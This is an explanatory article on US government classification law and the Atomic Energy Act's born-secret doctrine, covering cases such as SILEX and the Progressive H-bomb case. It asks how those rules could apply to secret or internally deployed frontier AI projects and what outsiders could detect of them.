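# State classification of frontier AI work and the born-secret doctrine

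## Basic terms of government secrecy and frontier AI

A government classifies information when it restricts who may see it, on the ground that disclosure would harm national security. In the United States, most classified information is secret because an official decided that it should be. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which Congress made secret from the moment anyone creates it. Officials call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Both systems long predate modern AI but now bear on it because the US government has begun to treat the most capable AI models as a security matter. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a cybersecurity order that encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government 30 days with a model before its release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

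If a state went further and ran the world's strongest AI project itself, in secret, outsiders' ability to detect it would depend partly on what the law allows insiders to disclose and to whom. It would also depend on how outsiders measure AI. At present they do this mostly by using the models that companies release, and a state would not need to release anything from a secret project.

### Ordinary classification

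The rules for ordinary classification, in which an official decides to make particular information secret, come from a presidential order, not a statute. The current order is *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Barack Obama signed that December. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the unit of the National Archives that supervises the system, named it as the source of the current rules in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), and the new appeal procedures that ISOO (2026) issued on 17 August 2026 are based on it. No replacement had appeared by early December. A president could replace the order without asking Congress, as Obama did with the previous one. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), blames this arrangement for many of the system's problems,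 because rules that the executive branch writes for itself produce too many secrets and give Congress and the courts too few chances to review them.

An official may classify a piece of information only if four conditions hold together:

- The official holds the authority to classify.
- The US government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
- The information belongs to one of eight subject categories.
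- The official concludes that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Several of the categories would cover AI work on an ordinary reading. They include cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems and projects. A test result showing that a model can break into well-defended networks would plausibly qualify.

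The authority to classify information starts with the president and vice president and is delegated in writing to agency heads and, through them, to officials they choose. Information is classified at one of three levels: Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The official who classifies it also sets a date for the secrecy to end, by default within ten years and in most cases within 25. Ten years may be short for a warship's design, but AI researchers measure the gap between leading models in months, so a ten-year secret about a model would last longer than any practical interest in the model itself.

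Very few classified documents result from an original decision to classify. Once an official has classified a fact, everyone who repeats or summarizes it must carry the marking forward, and this "derivative" classification needs no special authority. Agencies also write classification guides, which list the elements of a subject that staff must treat as secret. Harper gives the last government-wide figures, which count 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017. ISOO stopped publishing such totals because the agencies' data was poor. For an AI project, one guide approved by one official could cover every training run, test result and staff memo that followed.

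Getting access takes three things. An agency must find the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a security clearance. The person must sign a nondisclosure agreement. And the person must have a need to know, which the order defines as a determination "within the executive branch" that the recipient requires the specific information for a lawful government function. A Top Secret clearance therefore opens no particular file. (Special access programs narrow the circle further still.)

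Arvin Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* traces the need-to-know rule to 1940, when civilian scientists advising the government on weapons research agreed to give each person only the secret information his task required. They wanted largely to persuade the armed services that academics could be discreet. General Leslie Groves then enforced the rule strictly in the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Many employees of private corporations and universities worked on the project, but Quist notes that relatively few people even at the top of government knew its purpose before the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Need to know can thus keep a project's purpose from most of its workers and most of the government funding it.

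Under the order, officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and they may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. If followed, these limits would rule out much of what critics fear from a secret AI project. But they are hard to enforce, because the order gives nobody a right to sue over it and the main remedy is a complaint inside the executive branch. Someone who already has access may challenge a classification, members of the public may ask for a review, and both may appeal to a panel of senior officials whom only the president can overrule. According to ISOO, that panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half because an agency had missed its deadline for answering.

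The condition that matters most for AI is the one about ownership and control. A company produces information "by or for" the government when it trains a model under a defense contract, but not when it trains one with its own money for its own customers. If a contractor's employee comes up with something that seems to need classifying, the employee must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Cases between private and contract work depend on the word "control", which is not among the order's definitions. How broadly a government can interpret that word will largely determine what it could keep secret inside a private company.

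Suppose a physicist with no government job, contract or clearance designs a nuclear weapon on her own. Ordinary classification would not cover her notes, because the government neither owns nor controls them and no official has ruled on them. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, they are Restricted Data, the protected category of nuclear information, from the moment she writes them down. Doing the work is legal, but she may not share the result without authorization, and Quist points out that she might not even be allowed to possess it, for lack of a clearance or a need to know. In his account, the government can remove information from the category but cannot add it. He knew of no other kind of information that American law treats as secret from the moment it is created. Department of Energy regulations from 1998 soften this somewhat for private work by requiring the secretary or deputy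 secretary to make the determination personally and in writing.

### Frontier models and what outsiders see of them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that developers who do this can no longer withdraw access or monitor what people do with the model. Weights would also be the most sensitive thing in a secret project, because outsiders with a leaked copy could test the model themselves rather than rely on someone's description of it in a leaked memo.

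In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) prefer to speak of AI systems, which include not only a model's weights but also components such as the databases it can consult and the prompts it runs under, because these strongly affect what it can do. Two organizations with identical weights may therefore get quite different performance from them.

Stix and colleagues also give the usual definition of internal deployment: making an AI system available for access or use only within the organization that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. That definition is better for studying how companies automate their own research, but the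 older one is more useful for studying the visibility of a secret project, since the models of interest are those that outsiders cannot use. A state that built a frontier model and kept it for its own agencies would be deploying it internally on a national scale. Stix and colleagues leave government projects out of their analysis, but they remark that many of the same concerns would remain if companies merged with such projects or came under soft nationalization.

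Most public knowledge of AI capability comes from released models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into a single capability index. By that index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. By the same index, the most capable models with published weights have trailed the closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Policymakers rely on figures like these, but the underlying data lists models by release date, so the index compares only released American models with released Chinese ones. A stronger model kept in a closed facility by either government would not change the seven-month average.

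Even for released models, the measurements are less reliable than they look. Scores for frontier models come mostly from their developers, and independent checks arrive weeks to months after release, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). Outside evaluators with early access often get only what *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls black-box access, meaning they can query the model and read its outputs but cannot examine its internals. Release at least lets many people independent of the developer try the model and compare results.

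That check does not cover internal models, and there is good evidence that they are already more advanced than public ones. In November 2026, Madison Mills's Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* drew on more than two dozen sources to report that some employees at both companies think their unreleased models are too dangerous to release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already found that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models, and least about those used internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that internal models are "upstream" of public ones. Companies use them to speed up research, so choices that no outsider can examine determine which products appear later, and when. Reporting laws do not yet provide the missing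 information. California requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice asks for a description of how a model has been used, but Charnock and colleagues found that neither specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployment or what they should make public.

Outsiders learn about companies' AI work through leaks, boasts and sales. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, asked researchers what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected public deployment. Those who thought the capabilities would spread anyway pointed to commercial pressure, insiders leaking milestones and a culture of bragging. A classified state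 project would have no customers to win, and its staff would have signed nondisclosure agreements backed by heavier penalties than any company can impose. Of the pressures the researchers named, only leaks would remain significant, and leakers would face much greater risk.

### Four things an observer might want to know

An outsider may learn one thing about a project without learning the rest, so it helps to ask separately whether outsiders can tell that the project exists, how large it is, what its models can do, and who controls them.

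The *existence* of a company's project is usually the easiest fact to establish, but the existence of a government project may itself be classified. In that case, Executive Order 13526 allows an agency that receives a request for records to refuse to confirm or deny that it has any. Knowing that a project exists also doesn't reveal its aim. Thousands of people who worked on the Manhattan Project could see that something was going on but had no idea that it was a bomb.

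*Size* means staff, money, chips and electricity. Under the order, the government may classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if combining them reveals something that meets the standard for secrecy. For example, the total number of chips purchased could be classified even if each purchase was not. The rule covers only the government's own information, so it does not stop an outsider from adding up what is publicly visible. Size is an imperfect guide to performance, however. Charnock and colleagues note that computing power used while a model is running can raise its abilities far beyond what its training alone would suggest, and for this reason they want companies to disclose how much of that computing goes to internal models.

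*Capability* is what the models can do, and it is the hardest to infer from a distance. A developer can announce it, as Anthropic did when it published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing the model. A government could do the same, or could show a few results to allies and rivals and hide the rest. Outsiders would then have no independent way to check the claimed capability.

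*Control* concerns who may use the models, who sets their tasks and who can stop them. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report roughly how many employees can use an internal model, how senior they are and what limits apply to each tier. Control matters most when there is concentration of capability, meaning that one organization or a handful of people hold AI far stronger than anyone else's. It can also be the least visible of the four, since nationalization need not involve a change of owner. A company might remain privately owned and keep the weights on its own servers while a classified contract gave an agency the final say over who used them.

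## How the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear information secret from creation

Physicists were the first to keep nuclear research secret, and no law required them to. In early 1939, weeks after chemists in Berlin showed that neutrons split the uranium nucleus, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to withhold results that might help Nazi Germany build a bomb. This first attempt failed, partly because of poor communication with the French group and partly because American physicists disagreed about whether secrecy was needed. The government's uranium committee was not interested in imposing controls. In April 1940, a Navy admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves however they saw fit, since the government would do nothing.

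By June, Gregory Breit, a member of the National Academy of Sciences, was running a committee that read papers on fission before publication and sent the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Journals would eventually print the withheld papers under their original dates, so that authors kept the credit for being first.

Quist thinks withholding papers may have changed the course of the German program. One withheld paper reported measurements of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But Berkeley scientists still published their discovery of neptunium, which gave a clue that a plutonium bomb might be possible, and annoyed British scientists had their embassy protest. A Soviet physicist noticed how few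 American articles on the atomic nucleus appeared in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

Self-censorship worked only while authors saw the danger and agreed to delay publication, and after Hiroshima Congress wanted a rule that did not depend on anyone's agreement.

### The Acts of 1946 and 1954

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of an atomic energy law, introduced in December 1945, would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only the related technical information. Lawmakers found that they could not separate the two. One witness told them that scientific knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". News of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada broke in early 1946, and Congress already doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough. The Atomic Energy Act, which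 became law on 1 August 1946, therefore controlled nearly all atomic energy information, including basic science. It called this information Restricted Data and put a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of it. The Department of Energy now holds the commission's secrecy powers.

James Newman and Byron Miller criticized this secrecy in a 1948 book that Quist quotes, comparing the country to a tribe that has walled up an image of its war god for fear that someone will steal or copy it.

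The 1946 Act suited a government monopoly. The government controlled everything from uranium mining to bomb assembly and owned nearly all the fissionable material in the country, so almost all new nuclear information came from its facilities. By 1954 that was about to change, because American companies wanted to build power reactors and President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly nations. Congress replaced the Act that August but barely changed the definition of Restricted Data. It added the design of weapons to their manufacture and use, and expanded the materials covered to include fuel for fusion reactors.

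The larger change was that the 1954 Act loosened the test for release. Under the 1946 Act, the commission could release information only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security", a severe test because nearly any disclosure has some adverse effect. Under the 1954 Act, it had to find only that publication posed no "undue risk", which lets officials weigh the harm against the benefits. The new Act also required the commission to review continuously what it could declassify.

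In April 1955 the commission began issuing access permits, which let companies use Restricted Data relevant to civilian nuclear energy in their own business. The permits helped create a lasting problem for the doctrine, because companies could now make nuclear discoveries that the government had not ordered or funded.

### From "all data" to born secret

The 1954 definition, still in force, covers "all data concerning" three subjects:

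- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons";
- the making of special nuclear material, which chiefly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of such material to produce energy.

It then leaves out data "declassified or removed from the Restricted Data category" under section 142 of the Act.

The born-secret reading follows from the order of these steps. Restricted Data includes all data on the three subjects except what the government has removed. A fact about bomb design that somebody discovers this morning is therefore Restricted Data at once, because no official has seen it yet, let alone removed it. The definition applies regardless of who made the discovery, where, or with whose money. It also applies regardless of nationality. Quist points out that the Act has a special procedure for removing information about other countries' nuclear programs from the category,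 which makes sense only if such information starts inside it.

Quist explains that Congress wrote the law this way on the theory that a new nuclear discovery might matter so much to national security that it needs to be controlled immediately, before any official has ruled on it.

The Act does not use the terms "born secret" or "born classified." Both are labels for an interpretation of it. The Department of Energy's proposed regulation *Information Classification* (1997) says in its accompanying explanation that the definition "has been interpreted to mean" that everything within it is automatically classified. There are several arguments against that reading, or at least against its broadest form.

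One objection to the born-secret reading is that the Act nowhere states that Restricted Data is classified. It defines the category, restricts access to it and provides for "declassification", from which readers infer that the data must have been classified to begin with. This objection is weak, since the restrictions apply whatever one calls the data. A historical objection is harder to answer. In 1946 nearly all nuclear information came from a secret government project, so "all data" described, in practice, the government's own secrets. Congress then kept the definition largely unchanged as private research grew. On this view, the definition did not have to settle whether it covered a private citizen's ideas, because hardly any private citizens were in a position to have them. However, the definition contains no exception for private work, and Congress did not add one in 1954, when it was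 deliberately inviting companies into the field.

The government's own practice has also been less strict than the doctrine. Since the late 1960s, it has let researchers work openly on new methods of isotope separation (sorting atoms by weight, which is how plants enrich uranium) until a method shows "reasonable potential for the separation of practical quantities" of special nuclear material. The secrecy rules apply from that point. The exception does not cover the two established methods, gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge. Quist jokes that information on the newer methods becomes classified at "adolescence". If every fact about enrichment were secret from birth and officials could not declassify any of it in advance, this policy would be unlawful. The policy fits the doctrine if it is treated as a standing decision to declassify early-stage research, but then officials have considerable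 control over when the secrecy begins.

Another objection is that the Constitution does not let Congress make a private person's own speech secret in advance. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists wrote in *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (Secrecy News, 2001) that no court had settled the question.

The born-secret reading fits the words of the statute better. The objections to it are much stronger as reasons to limit the doctrine to information with some connection to government work than as arguments against that reading.

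### How information leaves the category

The Act provides three exits, each with its own decision-makers.

| Where the information goes | Who decides | What they must find | Can it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassified | Department of Energy (jointly with Defense if it mainly concerns military use of weapons) | Publication poses no undue risk to the common defense and security | Traditionally no |
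| Formerly Restricted Data | Energy and Defense jointly | It relates mainly to military use of nuclear weapons, and ordinary security rules can protect it | Yes, by joint decision |
| Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information | Energy and the Director of National Intelligence jointly | It concerns a foreign nuclear program, intelligence work requires the move, and ordinary security rules can protect it | Yes, by joint decision |

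Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. Congress created the category in 1954 so that soldiers who handle nuclear weapons could see the information they needed with a normal military clearance instead of the special clearance for atomic energy information. It typically covers facts such as where the military has deployed a weapon, rather than how the weapon works inside. The line between the two has blurred over the years. Secrecy News' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* quotes an Energy Department official who told an advisory board in 2010 that the category also held some of the most sensitive design information, including how weapons arm and fuze.

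In August 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress for power to return Formerly Restricted Data to the Restricted Data category, because the law then made removal from that category permanent. Congress has since granted that power. Under the present regulation, the Departments of Energy and Defense may return information if the need that justified its removal has ended, it would be better protected as Restricted Data, and the return serves national security. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) had recommended abolishing the Formerly Restricted Data category and moving anything that no longer needed special nuclear protection into the ordinary classification system.

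Section 146 of the Act gives the department no power to control information beyond what the law grants, and officials long took this to mean that they could not restrict information again after declassifying it. They came to regret some of their releases between 1955 and 1978, especially after India's nuclear explosion of 1974. In 1981 Congress let the department restrict certain unclassified nuclear information, including weapons designs that it had already declassified. The department has also claimed, by regulation, the power to classify new findings in a subject it had declassified earlier, unless they have spread widely in the open literature. Its 1997 explanation gives the example of reprocessing used reactor fuel, where the established methods are public but a major breakthrough might be classified.

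Ordinary secrets have a set date for declassification, but the regulations forbid automatic declassification of documents that contain Restricted Data. There is some technical reason for this policy, because old technology can still help a weapons program. Meserve, Albright and colleagues (1997), a panel of outside advisers to the Department of Energy, described how inspectors in Iraq in 1991 found a uranium enrichment program based on American machines from the 1940s, which most experts had considered obsolete. The oldest bomb designs may also be the most useful to a beginner, because they are the simplest.

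### New and privately generated information

The government ran this system for half a century without published regulations on what to classify. The Department of Energy issued the first in 1998, as Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and rewrote them in 2018. The regulations make an official responsible for deciding what is classified, which the Act does not do.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the director of the department's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination". To classify it, the director must find that its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. The factors include whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group build a weapon,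 and whether publication would benefit public discussion or the economy. The director starts from published lists of presumptions, under which detailed weapon designs are secret and basic science, including mathematics, is open. If there is "significant doubt" about the need for secrecy, the director may not classify the information. The regulations repeat the presidential order's bans on misusing secrecy and forbid anyone to withhold facts that concern only health, safety or the environment.

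So the regulations keep information born secret, but officials soon make a decision about it much like the one in ordinary classification. Quist doubts that the department can do this. As he reads the Act, information either meets the definition or does not, and an official has no discretion to exclude information that does. In practice, he says, officials consider two questions together: whether the information is within the definition and, if so, whether to declassify it immediately. The outcome is usually the same as under the regulations. The difference would matter if officials never considered the information, because in Quist's view it would stay secret indefinitely.

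The regulations give privately generated information extra protection from classification. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can decide to classify it, and the department must publish a notice of the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, though the notice need not disclose any details.

An inventor's results may fit the definition of Restricted Data for months before the secretary hears of them, and the regulations are unclear about whether the results are secret during that time. The regulations apply to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data, and they presume that new information within the definition is secret. But they also provide that the secretary "may" classify private information, which suggests that it is open until then. A cautious inventor would treat the results as secret in the meantime.

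The regulations are less permanent than the Act. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule that would have set expiry dates for many of its regulations, including Part 1045 after five years, unless the secretary extended them. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after critical comments, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 1045 ever lapsed, Restricted Data would remain, because Congress created it. Private researchers would face a harsher doctrine than they do now, because the personal decision by the secretary, the public notice and the "significant doubt" rule exist only in the regulations.

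If people with access to Restricted Data see what looks like a nuclear secret in a newspaper, they must not confirm that it is accurate or even that it is secret. A leak does not by itself declassify the information, but the Department of Energy will consider declassifying it if the source is authoritative enough.

### Penalties and injunctions

Under the Atomic Energy Act's criminal sections on Restricted Data, guilt depends on what a person does with the data and on what that person intends or has reason to believe, not merely on the information's status as Restricted Data.

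Section 224 applies to anyone who communicates Restricted Data, including people who obtained it lawfully. If they intend to injure the United States or secure an advantage for a foreign nation, they can receive a life sentence. If they only have "reason to believe" that the data will be used for either purpose, the maximum is ten years. Sections 225 and 226 cover acquiring the data and tampering with it, and they require the same intent that carries a life sentence under section 224. Section 227 covers current and former officials, members of the armed forces, contractors and licensees who knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorized person. It applies whatever their motive, but the maximum punishment is a $12,500 fine.

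Although Quist doubts whether the physicist who designs a nuclear weapon on her own may keep her notes, these sections do not make keeping them a crime unless she acquired Restricted Data with intent to do harm. She risks prosecution once she shows the notes to someone. Even then, prosecutors would have to prove at least that she had reason to believe the data would be used to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. A jury might be easily persuaded of this for a detailed weapon design, especially if she published it, since every foreign government could then read it.

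Section 232 lets the attorney general ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is about to violate the Act, and the court may grant it once the government shows that a violation is coming. A private person's disclosure is generally a violation only if that person has the required intent or "reason to believe," so the government must also show that intent or reason to get an injunction. The government can help supply the reason itself by sending an author an official letter explaining why an article is dangerous.

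A letter or a telephone call has usually been enough to get private parties to comply. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. Quist knows of only one lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply, the 1979 case against *The Progressive* magazine.

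### Centrifuges, laser fusion and SILEX

With so little litigation, the best evidence of how the doctrine treats private research comes from companies that worked on enrichment and fusion.

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas until the heavier atoms collect toward the outside. In the mid-to-late 1960s, four American companies were researching the method privately under access permits. The Atomic Energy Commission asked them to stop, and they did. Quist counts this among the disputes over privately generated Restricted Data, but it is not a clear example, because the companies had started with the commission's permission to use its secrets and refusing the request could have put that access at risk. They could still explore unfamiliar separation methods openly until a method showed reasonable potential. That policy appeared in Federal Register notices of 1967 and 1972,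 which gave no such freedom to centrifuge work and did not disclose what the four companies had achieved. Under the 1972 notice, "any person" who had demonstrated a new separation process also had to report it to the commission and receive guidance on secrecy. This requirement shows a practical weakness in the born-secret idea, since the government cannot protect a private discovery it does not know about.

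In the early 1970s KMS Fusion, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, founded by the physicist Keeve Siegel, tried to produce energy by compressing tiny pellets of fuel with lasers. A hydrogen bomb also compresses and ignites fusion fuel, and the government still classifies some pellet designs because they reveal too much about weapons. According to Secrecy News, Bryan Siebert, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification, recalled that officials had considered some of the company's technology to be classified. By most accounts the Atomic Energy Commission first objected to the work, then let it continue under a contract at the company's own expense. In 1974 the company announced that its lasers had produced fusion neutrons, but outsiders did not learn the pellet design behind the result. Some details of this history may be unreliable, since Siebert called one popular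 account of the case "inaccurate in many ways". When a company works under a contract like this, the government can restrict its results because they come from contract work, and has much less need to claim that they were secret from birth.

The clearest case is SILEX, short for "separation of isotopes by laser excitation". Silex Systems, an Australian company, began developing the process in 1992. In 1996 USEC, the American enrichment company that the government owned until 1998, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it further. In June 2001 the secretary of energy classified certain elements of the process as privately generated Restricted Data, the first such decision under the 1998 regulations. The secretary did so because cheaper enrichment could help bomb-makers as well as power companies. A department official told Aftergood that the process had been "non-adversarial" and that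 the owners would not contest the decision.

Companies continued to develop SILEX under security rules after it was classified, and in 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial plant based on it. The secrecy may even have been commercially tolerable for an enrichment company, because it also kept competitors out.

The public notice in the Federal Register (2001) took up part of a page. It named both companies, gave the dates above and described the process as innovative. Its only description of the information the secretary had classified was that it "pertains to certain elements of the SILEX process". Readers could learn that a secret existed, who held it and what it was for, which is more than outsiders learn about most secrets. The notice gave no information about how well the process worked.

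Before 1998 the public did not get even that. Secrecy News once described SILEX as the only time the government had classified private information under the Act. It published a correction after Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then head of the Office of Classification, recalled at least one other case, involving a technology similar to another form of laser enrichment. He did not name the company or the year. Since a specialist publication on government secrecy missed this case, there may well be others. Weston-Dawkes also spoke of "a long history" of officials approaching people in the private sector about work that needed review.

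No independent inventor resisted in any of these cases. The centrifuge companies held government permits, KMS Fusion ended up under contract, and the owners of SILEX cooperated. Companies that want to sell nuclear technology have strong reasons to comply, whatever they think of the doctrine, because they need licenses, enriched material and government goodwill. Their compliance is good evidence that the government can keep a private process secret when its owner depends on the government, but much weaker evidence of whether the law would hold against an owner who did not.

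### Doubts inside the Department of Energy

Some of the most searching criticism of the system has come from the Department of Energy, which runs it. The department's *Classification Policy Study* (1993), which a contractor completed in July 1992, was the first fundamental review of nuclear weapons classification since 1946. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) judged it perhaps the most thoughtful and self-critical assessment of classification policy that any government agency had carried out.

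The study drew on more than 200 interviews and started from the premise that secrecy can delay the spread of nuclear weapons but cannot prevent it. Countries have obtained the technology through spying, purchases, foreign aid and open literature, and the main reason more countries do not have the bomb is that many governments capable of building one chose not to. The working group considered scrapping Restricted Data and putting nuclear secrets under the president's ordinary classification rules. That would have been more flexible, but the group thought the existing system was better designed to protect scientific and technical information over long periods. It recommended keeping the system with changes to the Act, and noted that many people had serious reservations about reopening the Act at all.

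By 1997 the department was openly uneasy with the born-secret idea. In explaining its proposed regulations, it wrote that automatic secrecy had made sense in 1946, when the government wanted to protect most nuclear information. Nearly fifty years of declassification had since reduced the secrets to parts of five fields: weapon design and use, weapon and material production, laser-type fusion, military reactors, and isotope separation. The department expected most new information to add detail in areas its guidance already covered. Officials would apply the criteria to anything really new. The department wrote that this approach "de-emphasizes, but does not abolish" the born-classified concept, and that abolishing it would take an amendment to the Act. The private cases above all involved fusion or isotope separation, so the narrowing would not have exempted any of those companies.

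In August 1997, Meserve and colleagues recommended that the department support, at an appropriate time, amending the law so that nothing would be classified without an affirmative act by the government. They thought bomb designs deserved strict secrecy for as long as the designs remained useful, but worried that a system that covers too much spreads protection too thinly, slows research and leads staff to take the rules lightly. Congress has not adopted the change, and in August 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still carried the 1954 definition, which begins with "all data".

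## Whether AI models and research could be secret from creation

The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information, so most AI research falls outside it. The born-secret idea could still reach AI in two ways. A model might hold or produce nuclear weapons information and so come under the existing Act, or Congress might pass a similar law for AI research itself. Either way, the result would eventually depend on whether courts would silence private people who had never had access to government secrets. Only one American court has directly addressed that question, in the 1979 case against *The Progressive*, where the defendant had put the secret together from public sources, much as a language model might.

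### United States v. Progressive

Howard Morland was a freelance writer and anti-nuclear campaigner with an economics degree and five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a political monthly, commissioned him to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Over six months he read the public literature, toured weapons facilities with the Department of Energy's permission and interviewed employees, usually telling them who he was and what he was looking for. He had no security clearance and never had access to classified documents, though someone may have leaked him a classified idea, by accident or on purpose. He ended up with an outline of how the American hydrogen bomb works.

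The editors sent the article to the Department of Energy on 27 February 1979 and asked it to check the technical details. Two days later, the department's general counsel called to say that the article contained Restricted Data. The next day, another official offered to help rewrite the secret portions so that the magazine could print the rest. The magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued on 8 March.

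The case went to Robert Warren, a federal district judge in Milwaukee. The government argued that the article was secret from the moment Morland wrote it, even though he had done the work himself. His use of public sources was a harder problem for the government, which admitted that some of the information was public. It argued, as Warren (1979) put it in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Ordinary classification allows something similar only for the government's own information, but here the government claimed that power over facts a private citizen had compiled.

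The magazine filed a sworn statement from Theodore Postol, who worked at the Argonne National Laboratory, that any competent physicist could derive Morland's information from an encyclopedia article on the hydrogen bomb by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. The government's most important witness was Hans Bethe, whose *Scientific American* article the Atomic Energy Commission had cut in 1950. Bethe swore that the public literature did not reveal the design and that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programs knew it.

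Warren decided between the two sides' experts from their written statements, without letting either side cross-examine the other's. He also rejected a suggestion that he appoint a panel of independent experts, because he thought it would only add more opinions. The most important statements were classified. Morland and the editors refused the security clearances they needed to read them, because the nondisclosure agreements that came with a clearance would have limited what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then could not tell their clients what they had read.

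Warren found concepts in the article that were vital to the bomb and that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to the skill it had taken to select and connect the parts that were public. He cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, as proof that a capable person can work out from open material what remains hidden from others. He found that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists, but that it could help a medium-sized nation avoid approaches that don't work. Only five countries had the weapon at the time, some 26 years after the first American test.

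Warren then had to justify a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication. US courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court had allowed a narrow exception, such as for wartime troop movements, and Warren thought that technical details of the hydrogen bomb were the modern equivalent. The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of decision-making on Vietnam. Warren considered that case different because the history covered events at least three years old, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute was involved.

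He seems to have reached his decision because of the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would damage freedom of the press, but someone could correct the error later. If he wrongly allowed it, the mistake could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

That argument is too broad because it would justify suppressing almost anything that could conceivably lead to catastrophe, however unlikely. The possible loss would always outweigh the value of publishing a magazine article. Warren also concluded that the harm would be "direct, immediate and irreparable", even though by his own account it would occur only if a foreign government with a large industrial base used the article to speed up a weapons program.

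Warren's opinion supports the born-secret doctrine less than its fame suggests. He found that the article was dangerous, and added that the danger would have justified an injunction even if the Act had not authorized one. He did not hold that the government may suppress information merely because it fits the definition of Restricted Data, so a court could follow his opinion and still refuse to suppress Restricted Data that seemed harmless.

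Warren first offered to appoint five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists, and issued the injunction when that failed. According to the encyclopedia entry *U.S. v. The Progressive*, the order barred the defendants from disclosing anything in the article that the secretary of energy had designated as Restricted Data, and was to last until a full trial. A news report of the time, Papers Past's *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, adds that the magazine had to account for every copy and keep its notes, sketches and tapes in a safe place.

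The secret lasted about six months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a 1956 government report in the Los Alamos library that gave detailed information on hydrogen bomb design. The government replied that it had declassified the report by mistake, and in June Warren ruled that such a mistake did not put the contents in the public domain. Scientists at Argonne had meanwhile complained to a senator that the government's court filings confirmed that Morland's design was basically right, which nobody could have learned from open sources. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but a student newspaper at Berkeley printed it. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected facts about nuclear weapons as a hobby, sent another senator a letter that included his own design. The department classified that letter too, but the *Madison Press Connection* published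 it on 16 September.

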